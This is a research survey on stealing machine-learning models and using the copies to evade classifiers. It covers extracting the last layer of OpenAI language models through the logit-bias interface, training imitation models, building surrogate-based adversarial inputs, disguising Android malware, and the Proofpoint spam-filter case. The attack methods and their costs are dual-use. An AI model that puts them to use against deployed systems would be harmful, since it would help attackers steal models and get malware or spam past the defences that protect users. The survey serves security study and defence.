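The attack needs about 12 queries per parameter at every model size, which is far more than for logistic regression but predictable. It only works if the target returns its raw scores with 64-bit precision, so rounding the output is enough to stop it. Jagielski and Papernot mention follow-up work that extends the method to deeper networks.

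Some networks are much harder to copy than their size suggests. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a small network can output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. Suppose its output is nonzero for only one combination of three pixel values. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are about 16.8 million combinations, and the attacker may have to try most of them. Each additional pixel multiplies that number by 256. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so the proof is a poor guide to how many queries copying usually takes, but it shows that no method can copy every network with few queries.

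### One layer of a production language model

In 2024, researchers recovered exact information about the parameters of commercial language models for the first time. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked the last layer of five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Its last layer takes a list of h numbers, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one score per token:

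scores = W × hidden state

Because the model's width, h, is much smaller than the vocabulary, the scores can't vary freely. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, every set of three scores would lie on the same plane. The attacker can find h by collecting the scores for many random prompts and counting the independent directions in which they vary. Companies often keep h secret because it gives a clue to the model's total size. The attacker can also recover the output matrix W from the same scores, but only multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

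OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to make chosen tokens more likely. To recover the scores for all tokens, the attacker used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. The attacker then subtracted the bias to get the four tokens' scores relative to the reference, and repeated this across the vocabulary.

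| OpenAI model | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada (h = 1,024) | $1 | $4 |
| babbage (h = 2,048) | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. The $4 for ada covered up to 20 million queries, so a limit on the number of queries would have hindered this attack more than the fees did. The attacker gets only one layer, which can't generate text by itself. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers beneath it, and no immediate practical use for the one they had.

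OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user noticed that since early March the bias had still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the reported probabilities. This makes the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues had also developed versions that need no probabilities. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias required reveals the token's score. The most precise of these versions took 3.7 queries per score, against 0.25 for the method they used on OpenAI's models. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) still lists OpenAI's interfaces among those that let a user find the probability of any token.

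Finlayson and colleagues also estimated the queries and computing needed to recover the rest of the last layer, including most of the information hidden by the unknown matrix. Language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, which places the scores on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse, and the shape of the ellipse contains the missing information. The number of queries needed to fit the ellipse grows roughly with the cube of the width h, and the computing time grows with the sixth power. They did this for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. A model as wide as ada would need about 4,000 times as many queries and nearly 17 million times as much computing. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) still describes the cost as high in practice.

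Smaller facts about a model still take few queries to learn. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues show that 20 log-probabilities returned by a single call are enough to tell which number format a model uses internally. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers for its scores and that GPT-4o used a 16-bit format.

### Imitating a language model's text

An attacker who wants a working language model has to train one on text the target generates. *JudgeStealer* (2026) calls this functionality extraction, as opposed to the component extraction of Carlini and colleagues. In early work, Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and the copies picked up its style but were much less reliable on facts. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a sign that attacks developed on small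 image classifiers may not work on complex models.

More recent work is more favourable to the attacker. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) calls training on a closed model's text a common and effective way to improve a smaller model, and reports that imitating the teacher's wording and formatting significantly affects what the copy can do. Style and ability are therefore harder to separate than the early experiments suggested. *Imprinting* (2026) repeats the warning that imitation may not recover the teacher's underlying capabilities, but finds that it can transfer habits the attacker didn't seek. Even when students learned only from correct answers to ordinary tasks, their behaviour could shift with the teacher's leaning towards caution or towards getting the job done.

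The difference between accuracy and fidelity persists in language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks six attacks on the same target, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each attack had 1,000 queries and started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The attacks ranked differently by the copy's ability than by its agreement with the target. Because the same developer made the target and the starting model, some of that agreement may have existed before the first query.

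### Why published results are hard to compare

Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that few of the results can be compared directly. They sorted the attacks by what data the attacker has (the target's original data, related data, unrelated data or none), what the target returns (labels, probabilities or explanations), and whether the attacker uses the target's architecture. This gives 24 combinations. The largest contained at most 11 papers, and a quarter were empty. Directly comparing the scores of an attack that needs no data and one that uses the original training images is misleading, because the first may score lower and still be the greater threat.

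The 47 papers also used different measures, and none of the three usual ones (accuracy, fidelity, and the share of evasions that carry over to the target) appeared in all of them. Many reported the copy's accuracy without its fidelity, which can hide a poor match. For example, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists a digit classifier with 92.03% accuracy whose copy reached 98.13%. By the inequality above, the two can agree on at most 93.9% of inputs.

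Easy tasks may also make the attacks look more effective than they are. All but two of the papers tested on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits or the similar set of clothing pictures. One attack, which uses noise as its queries, copied digit classifiers but failed on CIFAR-10.

Oliynyk and colleagues say a fair test must give competing attacks the same kind of data, form of answer and knowledge of the architecture. It should use the same test images and report the target's accuracy alongside the copy's accuracy and fidelity. Researchers should also say whether either model, or any image generator they used, was pretrained, because pretraining can give the attacker knowledge that didn't come from the queries. *SoK* recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries, since a final score doesn't show how many queries a method saved.

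Even the number of queries is ambiguous. Some papers report the maximum number of queries they allowed, others report the number the attack needed, and some leave out the queries used to check the copy. A single request for an explanation can make the service run its model many times, so *SoK* asks researchers to say whether they are counting requests or model runs. Oliynyk and colleagues add that query fees don't include the cost of training the copy or finding a suitable architecture for it. There is also no settled way to price the original model, so it is difficult to say how much an attacker saves by copying it.

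The query budgets in the literature may also be unrealistic. Most of the experiments used up to 50,000 queries, and attacks without real data usually needed millions, at least 100 per image in the target's training set. Oliynyk and colleagues compare this with a survey of AI practitioners, in which most deployed models could not be queried from outside. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, and some models allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries.

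## How does a copy reveal the target's weak points?

Once an attacker has used their query budget to build a copy, they can test it as much as they like. The target's owner can't see, charge for or block these tests. In *'Security Theater'*, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) treat queries to the copy as unlimited and count only queries to the target toward the budget.

The attacker also knows the copy's parameters, so they can calculate its gradients and see which changes would move an input towards the boundary. Oliynyk and colleagues contrast training a substitute with estimating the target's own gradients through queries. The second method avoids any mismatch between the copy and the original, but it requires new queries for every input the attacker wants to disguise.

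### The shortest route across the boundary

In the earlier two-feature example, the attacker recovered weights of 2 and −1 and an offset of −1, so the decision boundary is the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1. Suppose the target flags every input with a positive total. The input (1, 0) has a total of 1, so the target flags it.

The attacker could cross the boundary by lowering x₁ by 0.5 or by raising x₂ by 1. The shortest route changes both features, in proportion to their weights:

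move = −total/(w₁² + w₂²) × (w₁, w₂) = −1/5 × (2, −1) = (−0.4, 0.2)

This moves the input to (0.6, 0.2), on the boundary and about 0.45 from where it started. Moving slightly further, to (0.58, 0.21), gives a total of −0.05, and the target lets the input through. The attacker can work this out on the copy and needs only one query to confirm it on the target.

A neural network's boundary is curved, so its gradient is a reliable guide only near the current input. Attackers therefore often take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. A faster method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step and changes every feature by the same amount, ε:

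new input = old input + ε × sign(gradient of the model's error)

In the example, this lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by ε. The total falls by 3ε, so an ε of one third takes the input to the boundary at about (0.67, 0.33). The route is slightly longer, but the largest change to any feature is 0.33, compared with 0.4 on the shortest route. This is useful for images, where a small change to every pixel can be hard to notice.

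### Seed, explore, exploit

Sethi and Kantardzic divide an attack into three phases, which they call Seed-Explore-Exploit. In the seed phase, the attacker finds an input that the target accepts as legitimate. A spammer could use an email from their own inbox. In the explore phase, the attacker probes the target to learn what else it accepts. In the exploit phase, the attacker uses this knowledge to generate attack inputs. There should be many more attack inputs than probes, or the probing wouldn't be worth the effort.

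They give two versions of the attack. The anchor-point attack doesn't involve a copy. The attacker picks an input that the target has accepted, adds random noise to its features and sends the result to the target. If the target accepts it, it becomes another anchor point that the attacker can start from. The amount of noise, R, depends on how the search is going:

R = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (accepted probes / probes so far)

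Sethi and Kantardzic scaled the features to run from 0 to 1 and set R_min to 0.1 and R_max to 0.5. If the target has accepted 80% of the probes, R is 0.42 and the attacker searches widely. If it has accepted only 20%, R is 0.18 and the attacker stays closer to inputs that are known to work.

To generate an attack input, the attacker takes two anchor points, adds a little noise to each and picks a random point on the line between them. If the target's boundary is straight, every point between two accepted points is also accepted, but if it is curved, the line may pass through a region that the target rejects.

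The reverse-engineering attack uses a copy and needs both an accepted and a rejected input. The attacker repeatedly takes one input of each kind, finds the point halfway between them, and moves a random distance from it at right angles to the line joining them. They send the resulting point to the target and add it to the accepted or rejected inputs, depending on the target's response. This keeps the queries close to the boundary between the two kinds while spreading them along it.

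In the two-feature example, the attacker might start with (0, 0.4), which the target accepts, and (1, 0.4), which it rejects. The midpoint is (0.5, 0.4), and a sideways move of 0.2 leads to (0.5, 0.2), which the target accepts. If the attacker next pairs this point with (1, 0.4), the midpoint is (0.75, 0.3), which the target rejects. The attacker now has an accepted point and a rejected point that are much closer together than the first pair.

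When the query budget runs out, the attacker trains a linear classifier on all the labelled probes and runs the anchor-point search on this copy instead of on the target. Because the attacker can check each candidate against the copy, they can raise the noise used to generate attack inputs from 0.1 to 0.5. This makes the inputs more varied and therefore harder to blacklist.

### Evasion rates on ten datasets

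Sethi and Kantardzic tested both attacks on ten datasets. Three came from security (spam, network intrusions and CAPTCHA records), and the other seven were ordinary classification tasks with one class treated as malicious. The attacker had 1,000 probes and generated 2,000 attack inputs. Random guessing found the seeds in fewer than 50 tries on average for every dataset. Linear target classifiers accepted an average of 97.7% of the inputs from the anchor-point attack and 91.2% of those from the reverse-engineering attack.

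The copy didn't have to be accurate. On KDD99, a collection of nearly half a million network connections, the copy labelled only 55% of the original data correctly, but 93% of the attack inputs got past the target. Sethi and Kantardzic explain that the attacker can draw every attack input from one region that both the copy and the target accept, so the copy doesn't need to reproduce the whole boundary. If it wrongly rejects inputs elsewhere, the attacker loses only some options.

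However, this target was also easy to evade. It had already accepted 91% of the anchor-point probes during exploration, so the 93% evasion rate is weak evidence that the copy helped. On Qsar, a chemistry dataset, a copy with only 42% accuracy led to 99% evasion, but the target had already accepted 99% of the probes. The spam and diabetes datasets are a better test because their targets accepted only half the probes. The reverse-engineering attack achieved 71% evasion on spam and 95% on diabetes.

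The researchers repeated the experiment with four types of nonlinear target but kept the copy linear. Averaging their published results over the ten datasets gives these evasion rates:

| Target | Anchor-point attack | Reverse-engineering attack | Reverse engineering, worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 98% | 91% | 71% (spam) |
| Nearest neighbours | 97% | 93% | 78% (credit) |
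| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 93% | 86% | 50% (theorem proving) |
| Random forest | 90% | 73% | 27% (KDD99) |
| Decision tree | 83% | 62% | 11% (spam) |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, 50 in this experiment, so a single straight boundary can match it poorly. On KDD99, the linear copy's evasion rate against the forest fell to 27%, while the anchor-point attack still reached 92%. Against the decision tree trained on spam, the two attacks' rates were only 11% and 8%. That tree relied on a few key features, and Sethi and Kantardzic think the attacks missed them by spreading their changes over all 57 features.

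On average, the anchor-point attack succeeded more often than the reverse-engineering attack against every type of target, so the main benefit of the copy in these experiments was more varied attack inputs. The copy did raise the success rate in some cases, such as from 48% to 84% against the support vector machine trained on spam.

The researchers also attacked classifiers that Google's Cloud Prediction service had trained on the three security datasets, without knowing what type of model Google used. The 1,000 probes cost about 50 cents. At least 97% of the attack inputs evaded each classifier, even though the copy of the spam classifier was only 48% accurate.

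### Accepted inputs that do no harm

These rates count an attack input as successful if the target accepts it, whether or not it could do harm. So an email containing none of the toy filter's three words is a successful evasion, even if it doesn't advertise anything. Both attacks look for inputs that the target classifies as legitimate, and neither has a step that keeps a sales pitch or malicious code intact.

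The attack inputs are also only points in feature space, and Huang and colleagues warned that such points may not match any real email. In the spam data, each point is a list of 57 numbers, and the noise changes each number separately. If the numbers were word frequencies, for example, they could add up to more than 100%. Sethi and Kantardzic did not build working spam or malware from their points, so the share of real attacks that get through could be much lower than 97.7% or 91.2%.

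Attacks on real files can be much slower. Papernot and colleagues describe one by Xu and others, who used a genetic algorithm to produce variants of malware until a detector classified them as harmless. Finding 500 such variants took six days. The method needed the detector's probabilities and so many queries that Xu and colleagues thought it unusable against a remote target. Some file formats are easier to exploit. Sethi and Kantardzic mention an attack that hides malicious code inside harmless PDF documents.

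This problem is smaller for image classifiers. Their features are the pixels themselves, so an attacker can turn any set of valid pixel values into an image and submit it. The attacker only has to keep the changes small enough that a person still sees the original object.

### Why errors carry over to the target

An evasion found on the copy is useful only if it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. If the copy is exact, as with logistic regression, every evasion transfers. With an approximate copy, transfer depends largely on whether the two models' gradients point in similar directions.

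Suppose the attacker's copy of the two-feature model has weights of 2 and −2 instead of 2 and −1. From (1, 0), the shortest route to the copy's boundary ends at (0.75, 0.25), but the target still flags that input. If the attacker goes twice as far in the same direction, to (0.5, 0.5), the target's total is −0.5 and the evasion works. A longer move can therefore make up for a moderately wrong direction, but not for a completely wrong one. An attacker using a copy with weights of 1 and 2, for example, would move parallel to the target's boundary and never cross it.

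Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the gradients, pixel by pixel, between their target digit classifier and each of nine surrogates. If the signs were unrelated, attacks built on the surrogate would amount to random noise for the target. A standard statistical test ruled out unrelated signs for all nine surrogates, with scores above 61,000, compared with 596 for two random sets of signs. The signs agreed most often in the centre of the image, where the digit is, and agreed more often as the surrogate's training progressed.

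The test shows that the gradients are related, but its score poorly predicts how well attacks will transfer. Of the nine surrogates, the one with the lowest score had the highest transfer rate.

A copy with high fidelity may still not share the target's mistakes. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained copies of three image classifiers under 180 different attack conditions. The copies reproduced the targets' correct answers significantly better than the targets' mistakes. One target was 93.6% accurate, so a copy could agree with it on 93.6% of test images without sharing any of its errors. This matters less to an attacker who uses gradients to create new errors than to one who wants to use the copy to find the target's existing mistakes, because the first can start from images that both models classify correctly.

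*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* adds that copies can agree with the target about equally often yet disagree with it on different inputs. An attacker who needs a particular input to get past the target therefore can't rely on a copy's overall agreement rate.

### Attacks on commercial image classifiers

Papernot and colleagues used their surrogates to attack classifiers of handwritten digits that three commercial services had trained for them. They altered 10,000 test images using the fast gradient sign method with an ε of 0.3. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the altered images when the surrogate's training had started from standard test images, and 78.72% when it had started from digits drawn on a trackpad.

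For the classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, the researchers used logistic regression as the surrogate and made only 800 queries to each target. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered images and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was also a form of logistic regression, which helps explain why a simple surrogate worked well.

An ε of 0.3 shifts every pixel by nearly a third of the full range, although the researchers judged that people could still read the digits. Smaller changes transferred far less often. On a digit classifier the team had trained itself, 22% of the altered images fooled the target at an ε of 0.25, compared with 85% at 0.5. The team also tried completely changing only some of the pixels. Altering 7% of the pixels gave an average transfer rate of 15%, and altering 29% gave 56%.

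Papernot and colleagues concluded from tests on a classifier of German traffic signs that a surrogate's accuracy does not correlate strongly with how well its attacks transfer. One surrogate was only 60% accurate, but its attacks transferred at least as well as those of two others with 71% accuracy. At an ε of 0.3, all three had transfer rates between 64% and 69%.

In their own digit experiments, however, the correlation between accuracy and transfer works out at about 0.88 across nine surrogate architectures. Much of this correlation comes from the three surrogates without convolutional layers, which had the lowest accuracy and the lowest transfer rates. An attacker can probably tolerate an inaccurate copy, but its attacks are likely to be weaker if the inaccuracy comes from an architecture that doesn't suit the task.

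### Copied translation systems

The best early evidence that copying itself helps find weak points comes from machine translation. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the English-to-German systems of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each system English sentences and trained a copy on the translations, at an estimated data cost of as little as $10. On news text, each copy scored within 0.6 points of its original on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference.

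Text can't change by a tiny amount in the way a pixel can. The attacker has to replace whole tokens, each of which the model represents as a list of numbers called an embedding. To replace a token with embedding e, the attacker looks for the embedding e′ that gives the lowest value of

(e′ − e) · gradient

where the gradient measures how the attacker's error function changes with the embedding. This is only an approximation, so Wallace and colleagues tried the best 50 candidates at every position and kept the one that worked best on the copy. For a sentence of 20 tokens, that means 1,000 trials for a single replacement. On the copy, these trials cost nothing but computing time.

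In one test on 200 sentences, researchers tried to turn a chosen word of the German translation into its opposite while changing as little of the English as possible.

| System | Attacks that fooled the copy | Share of those that also fooled the original | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |

Most attacks that worked on the copy failed on the original, but even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who generates many candidates and needs only a few to work. Some of the successful attacks caused serious errors, such as one in which changing a single token made a system translate a temperature of over 100°F as 22°C.

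Other attacks used a single phrase that worked on many different sentences. The researchers found a phrase that made Bing leave out both the phrase and everything after it when translating 76 of 100 test sentences. Adding another phrase to the end of a sentence made Systran's translation almost entirely unrelated to the one it gave without the phrase. Adding random tokens there instead changed the translation much less.

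Wallace and colleagues also tested whether attacks would transfer without a copy. They built attacks on a translation model trained on public data, without any answers from Google, and 8.8% of these attacks transferred to Google's system, about half the rate for the copy. In a separate experiment with their own models, 38% of attacks transferred from a copy to its target, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on different halves of the same data. Some transfer therefore comes from training similar models for the same task, and copying increases it.

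RAND's *Model Extraction* describes stolen large language models as possible "training ranges" where attackers could find weaknesses in the safeguards before attacking the original. It gives no figures on how often weaknesses found in a copy also exist in the original.

### When attacks don't transfer

Attacks built on a copy transfer less reliably to the target when the target's answers are partly random. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) tested this on networks that process images as pulses and generate those pulses partly at random. Copies matched these networks' labels on ordinary images as accurately as they matched conventional networks' labels, but attacks built on the copies transferred less often in 9 of 12 comparisons, by about 10 percentage points on average.

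On handwritten digits, the transfer rate fell from 53% to 25% with copies made by Papernot's method, but rose with some other methods. The paper suggests that the rate may have risen because each attack was tested with a single query, so a label that changed by chance could count as a success. The same randomness could help a real attacker, who may be able to resend an input until the attack succeeds.

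Another obstacle is adversarial training, in which the owner trains the target on altered inputs with their correct labels. Papernot and colleagues found that this protects the target only if the alterations used in training are large enough. They trained one digit classifier on images altered with an ε of 0.15 and attacked it with an ε of 0.3. Attacks built on a surrogate succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks that used the target's own gradients.

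The surrogate did better because the training had made the target's gradients uninformative near its training images without removing the errors further away. Papernot and colleagues call this gradient masking. The surrogate had not had that training, so its gradients still pointed towards those errors. When the researchers trained the target with an ε of 0.3, the surrogate's success rate fell to 1.3%, but it rose to 10% when the attacker used an ε of 0.4.

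The attacker can respond by using a surrogate that has also had adversarial training. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) measured the effect on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with four architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets. They trained each architecture both normally and adversarially. The table shows how many of the altered photographs the targets still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

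| Surrogate | Targets with adversarial training | Targets with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard training | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Surrogates with adversarial training were more effective against both kinds of target. The difference was largest against targets that also had adversarial training, which classified roughly 59% to 69% of unaltered photographs correctly. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes models rely more on the shape of an object, such as an animal's head and legs, and less on fine texture. Different models would then depend on the same features, so an attack on those features would work on many of them. They base this explanation on maps of the pixels that influenced the models' answers and show only a few, so it is less certain than the transfer results.

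In a larger study, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) got a different result for targets with standard training. They tested nine attacks on 181 models and found that the attacker does best when the surrogate and target are either both defended or both undefended. Against undefended ImageNet classifiers, undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate. Against defended targets, defended surrogates did better, as in the other study, but the advantage was as small as 1.7 points on ImageNet and 4.6 on CIFAR-10.

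The size of the changes may explain much of the disagreement. Awad and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, while Fenaux and colleagues allowed 4 on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10. The adversarial training also differed. Awad and colleagues trained their models to resist changes of only 2 levels, so their surrogates may have remained more similar to standard models than Fenaux and colleagues' defended surrogates did.

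Neither study made its surrogates by querying the target, so the results may not apply fully to copied models. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that an owner can gain some security by not revealing whether a model is defended. That secret is harder to keep from an exploratory attacker, who could prepare a few attacks on each kind of surrogate, send them all to the target and see which work.

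## How does knowledge of weak points grow and spread over time?

An attacker may need hours or days of queries to find a target's weak points, and the owner may change the target in the meantime. After the attack, other people can reuse what the attacker learned, sometimes against other products.

### How evasion rises with the query budget

Sethi and Kantardzic gave their attacker 1,000 probes in most experiments. They also tried other numbers of probes for the reverse-engineering attack, which trains a copy of the model, on three datasets where it had done relatively badly: spam, credit and theorem proving. The evasion rate rose until about 1,500 probes, then levelled off at around 85% on all three. The extra 500 probes mainly helped on spam, where the rate with 1,000 probes had been 71%, compared with 80% on credit and 87% on theorem proving.

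Sethi and Kantardzic use learning theory to explain the plateau. The more accurate a model is, the more examples it takes to improve it. Beyond 1,500 probes, the attack inputs also stopped becoming more varied. An attacker who has to pay or wait for each query therefore has little reason to send many more.

An attacker who has practised may need only a few queries to disguise each malicious input. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) attacks Android malware detectors that return only a label. The attacker disguises a malicious app by adding pieces of code from harmless apps, without changing what the malware does. The attacker uses reinforcement learning on a surrogate to train a policy, a model that chooses which piece to add next and when to query the target.

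When the surrogate and the target had the same design but different training data, 96.6% of the malicious apps got past the target within 20 queries, with an average of 3.6 queries per app. A policy that chose at random got 62.6% through, with an average of 10 queries. When the attacker finished disguising the apps on the surrogate and sent them to the target without further changes, only 59.4% got through, so the target's answers helped even an attacker with a good surrogate. However, McFadden and colleagues trained their surrogates on separate sets of labelled apps, and a copy trained on the target's answers might do better or worse.

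### Slow probing and varied attacks

An owner could easily notice a thousand queries in a few minutes. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore expect a patient attacker to spread the queries over time and over different kinds of input. The query budget then depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait. The anchor-point attack, which works without a copy of the model, suits an attacker who wants results before the owner can react.

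Variety also helps once the attack itself begins. Many security systems keep a blocklist of known malicious inputs, and modern blocklists also reject inputs that closely resemble those on the list. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated this defence. The attacker sent 2,000 attack inputs, the owner put them all on a blocklist, and the attacker generated 2,000 more without any new probing. The blocklist rejected a new input if its distance from a listed one was less than

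0.1 × √d

where d is the number of features. This stopped 45% of the anchor-point inputs on average. On eight of the ten datasets, it stopped none of the reverse-engineering inputs.

For the spam data, which have 57 features, the blocklist covers a radius of about 0.76 around each listed input. The average distance from an attack input to its five nearest neighbours was 0.96 for the anchor-point attack, so many inputs probably had at least one neighbour within that radius. The average for the reverse-engineering attack was 2.04, far outside the radius.

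The owner could widen the radius, but the blocklist would then reject more legitimate inputs. An anchor-point attacker has no copy of the model to check inputs on. They could add more noise to vary their inputs, but the evasion rate falls quickly as the inputs move away from those the target has accepted.

The simulation favors the owner by assuming that they identify all of the first 2,000 attack inputs. It also favors the attacker, because a spammer who has to keep a sales pitch intact has less room to vary the message.

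### When the target changes

Slow probing also gives the owner time to change the target. At one probe a minute, 1,000 probes take nearly 17 hours. If the owner updates the target once during that time, the attacker trains the copy on answers from two different models. If the owner updates it every five minutes, each version answers only five probes.

An outdated copy can still be useful, because an update stops an evasion only if it moves the boundary at that weak point. In the toy spam filter, which blocks emails that score 3 or more, an email with "sale" and "meeting" scored 1. Suppose the owner raises "free" from 2 points to 4. The copy is now wrong about many emails, but this one still scores 1. If the owner instead changes "meeting" from −2 to −1, the email scores 2 and still gets through. The filter blocks it only if "meeting" stops lowering the score. An evasion that scores well below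 the threshold can therefore survive small updates, and the attacker needs only one query to check whether it still works.

*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) examined how much commercial services changed from year to year, using more than 1.7 million queries and answers from 2020 to 2022. For services that recognise emotions in faces, over 99% of the labels usually stayed the same from one year to the next. The biggest change was in Amazon's service for judging whether a text is positive or negative. Between 2020 and 2021, only 83.2% of its labels for a set of film reviews stayed the same, but the following year 99.4% did.

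A perfect copy of Amazon's 2020 model would therefore have had 83.2% fidelity to the 2021 model on those reviews. Liang and colleagues trained a new copy on each year's answers rather than testing old copies in this way, and found no consistent trend in how hard the services were to copy. After the 2021 changes, the new copy's fidelity was 2.4 percentage points lower for Amazon's service, but 5.9 points higher for Microsoft's on one set of faces. The data end in 2022, so they are a poor guide to how often providers update their models now.

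Replacing a model with a more robust one leaves many of the old weak points in place. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compared seven CIFAR-10 classifiers already trained to resist altered images. In one replacement, the share of test images that an attacker could alter to fool the classifier fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. But 6.3% of the test images were safe under the old model and vulnerable under the new one, so 34.35% were vulnerable under both, which is more than four fifths of the old model's weak points.

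Their figures for ten such replacements imply that between 76% and 86% of the vulnerable images stayed vulnerable. The researchers searched for new alterations against each model, so an attacker might need a new alteration even for an image that is still vulnerable. Across all replacements with a more robust model, about 2% to 6% of images became vulnerable.

Altered inputs that an attacker has already prepared are more fragile. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines Magika, a model that Gmail uses to identify an attached file's type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file goes to the wrong scanner, which may miss the malware. Google had published the model, so an attacker could prepare altered files on an exact copy without sending any queries.

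Changing ten bytes of a file fooled the published model about 90% of the time. When the researchers tested such files on a model with the same design but a different random starting point, the success rate fell to 35%. It rose when they trained more models of their own and searched for changes that fooled all of them at once. With enough models, the attack worked almost as well as one prepared on the target itself.

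The policy that McFadden and colleagues trained stayed effective over time much better than these prepared files. It evaded the target 96.6% of the time even when the surrogate and the target were trained on data from different years. A policy can try another disguise based on the target's output, so it doesn't depend on the exact position of the boundary.

### Adversarial drift

The inputs to a classifier change over time even if nobody is trying to evade it. Spam filters, for example, encounter new products and new slang. Researchers call this drift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) uses the term adversarial drift for changes that attackers make to get past the classifier in use. These changes depend on the classifier, since a spammer has no reason to write "Sa1e" unless the filter penalises "sale".

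Owners can use drift detectors to learn when a model needs retraining. Most detectors are designed on the assumption that changes in the data have nothing to do with the classifier, so an attacker may be able to manipulate the detector as well. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) studies attacks on a drift detector and a malware classifier together.

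Retraining a model to keep up with ordinary drift may do little against adversarial drift. McFadden and colleagues tested this on three years of Android apps, with an attacker who trained a policy once and never updated it. The table shows the detectors' average F1 score on undisguised apps and the average share of disguised malware that got through. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 100.

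| How the owner trained the detector | F1 score | Disguised malware that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on ordinary apps | 26.7 | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining on 400 recent apps | 49.8 | 88.5% |
| Once, with disguised malware included | 29.5 | 0.4% |
| Once with disguised malware, then monthly on recent apps | 47.9 | 20.6% |
| Monthly on recent apps and newly disguised malware | 49.0 | 0.8% |

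Retraining the detector every month nearly doubled its F1 score but barely affected the attack, because the recent apps used for retraining didn't include malware disguised in this way. When the owner had already trained the detector on disguised malware, later retraining on ordinary apps undid part of the protection. An owner who wants to stop a known attack therefore has to keep including examples of it in the training data.

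A detector also becomes easier to attack if it isn't updated. In a separate test, the attack succeeded on 78.7% of malware from the year after the target's training data, and on 95.4% of malware from three years after.

The near-zero evasion rates hold only if the attacker learns nothing new. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained detectors on malware disguised with only half of the available code pieces. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who could use all the pieces succeeded 91.3% of the time. This attacker had full access to the detector and trained a new policy against it, so the figures are a worst case for the owner.

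Some attackers already automate repeated probing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, which the company links to Russian espionage, that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. It doesn't report that the group trained copies of the security products. Those who copy language models also follow updates closely. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

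### The Proofpoint case

Researchers copied a commercial spam filter in 2019, and the public records of the case show how knowledge of a weak point can spread. The filter was part of Proofpoint Email Protection, which companies use to screen incoming email. It wrote its scores into each email's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. The researchers collected these scores, trained a copycat model on them and used it to work out how to write emails that would score well.

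They presented the attack in 2019 at DerbyCon, a security conference, and published their code as Proof Pudding. On 30 March 2020, the attack was added to the standard public list of security flaws as CVE-2019-20634. The entry, reproduced by OpenCVE (2020), covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019 and explains in three sentences how the attack works.

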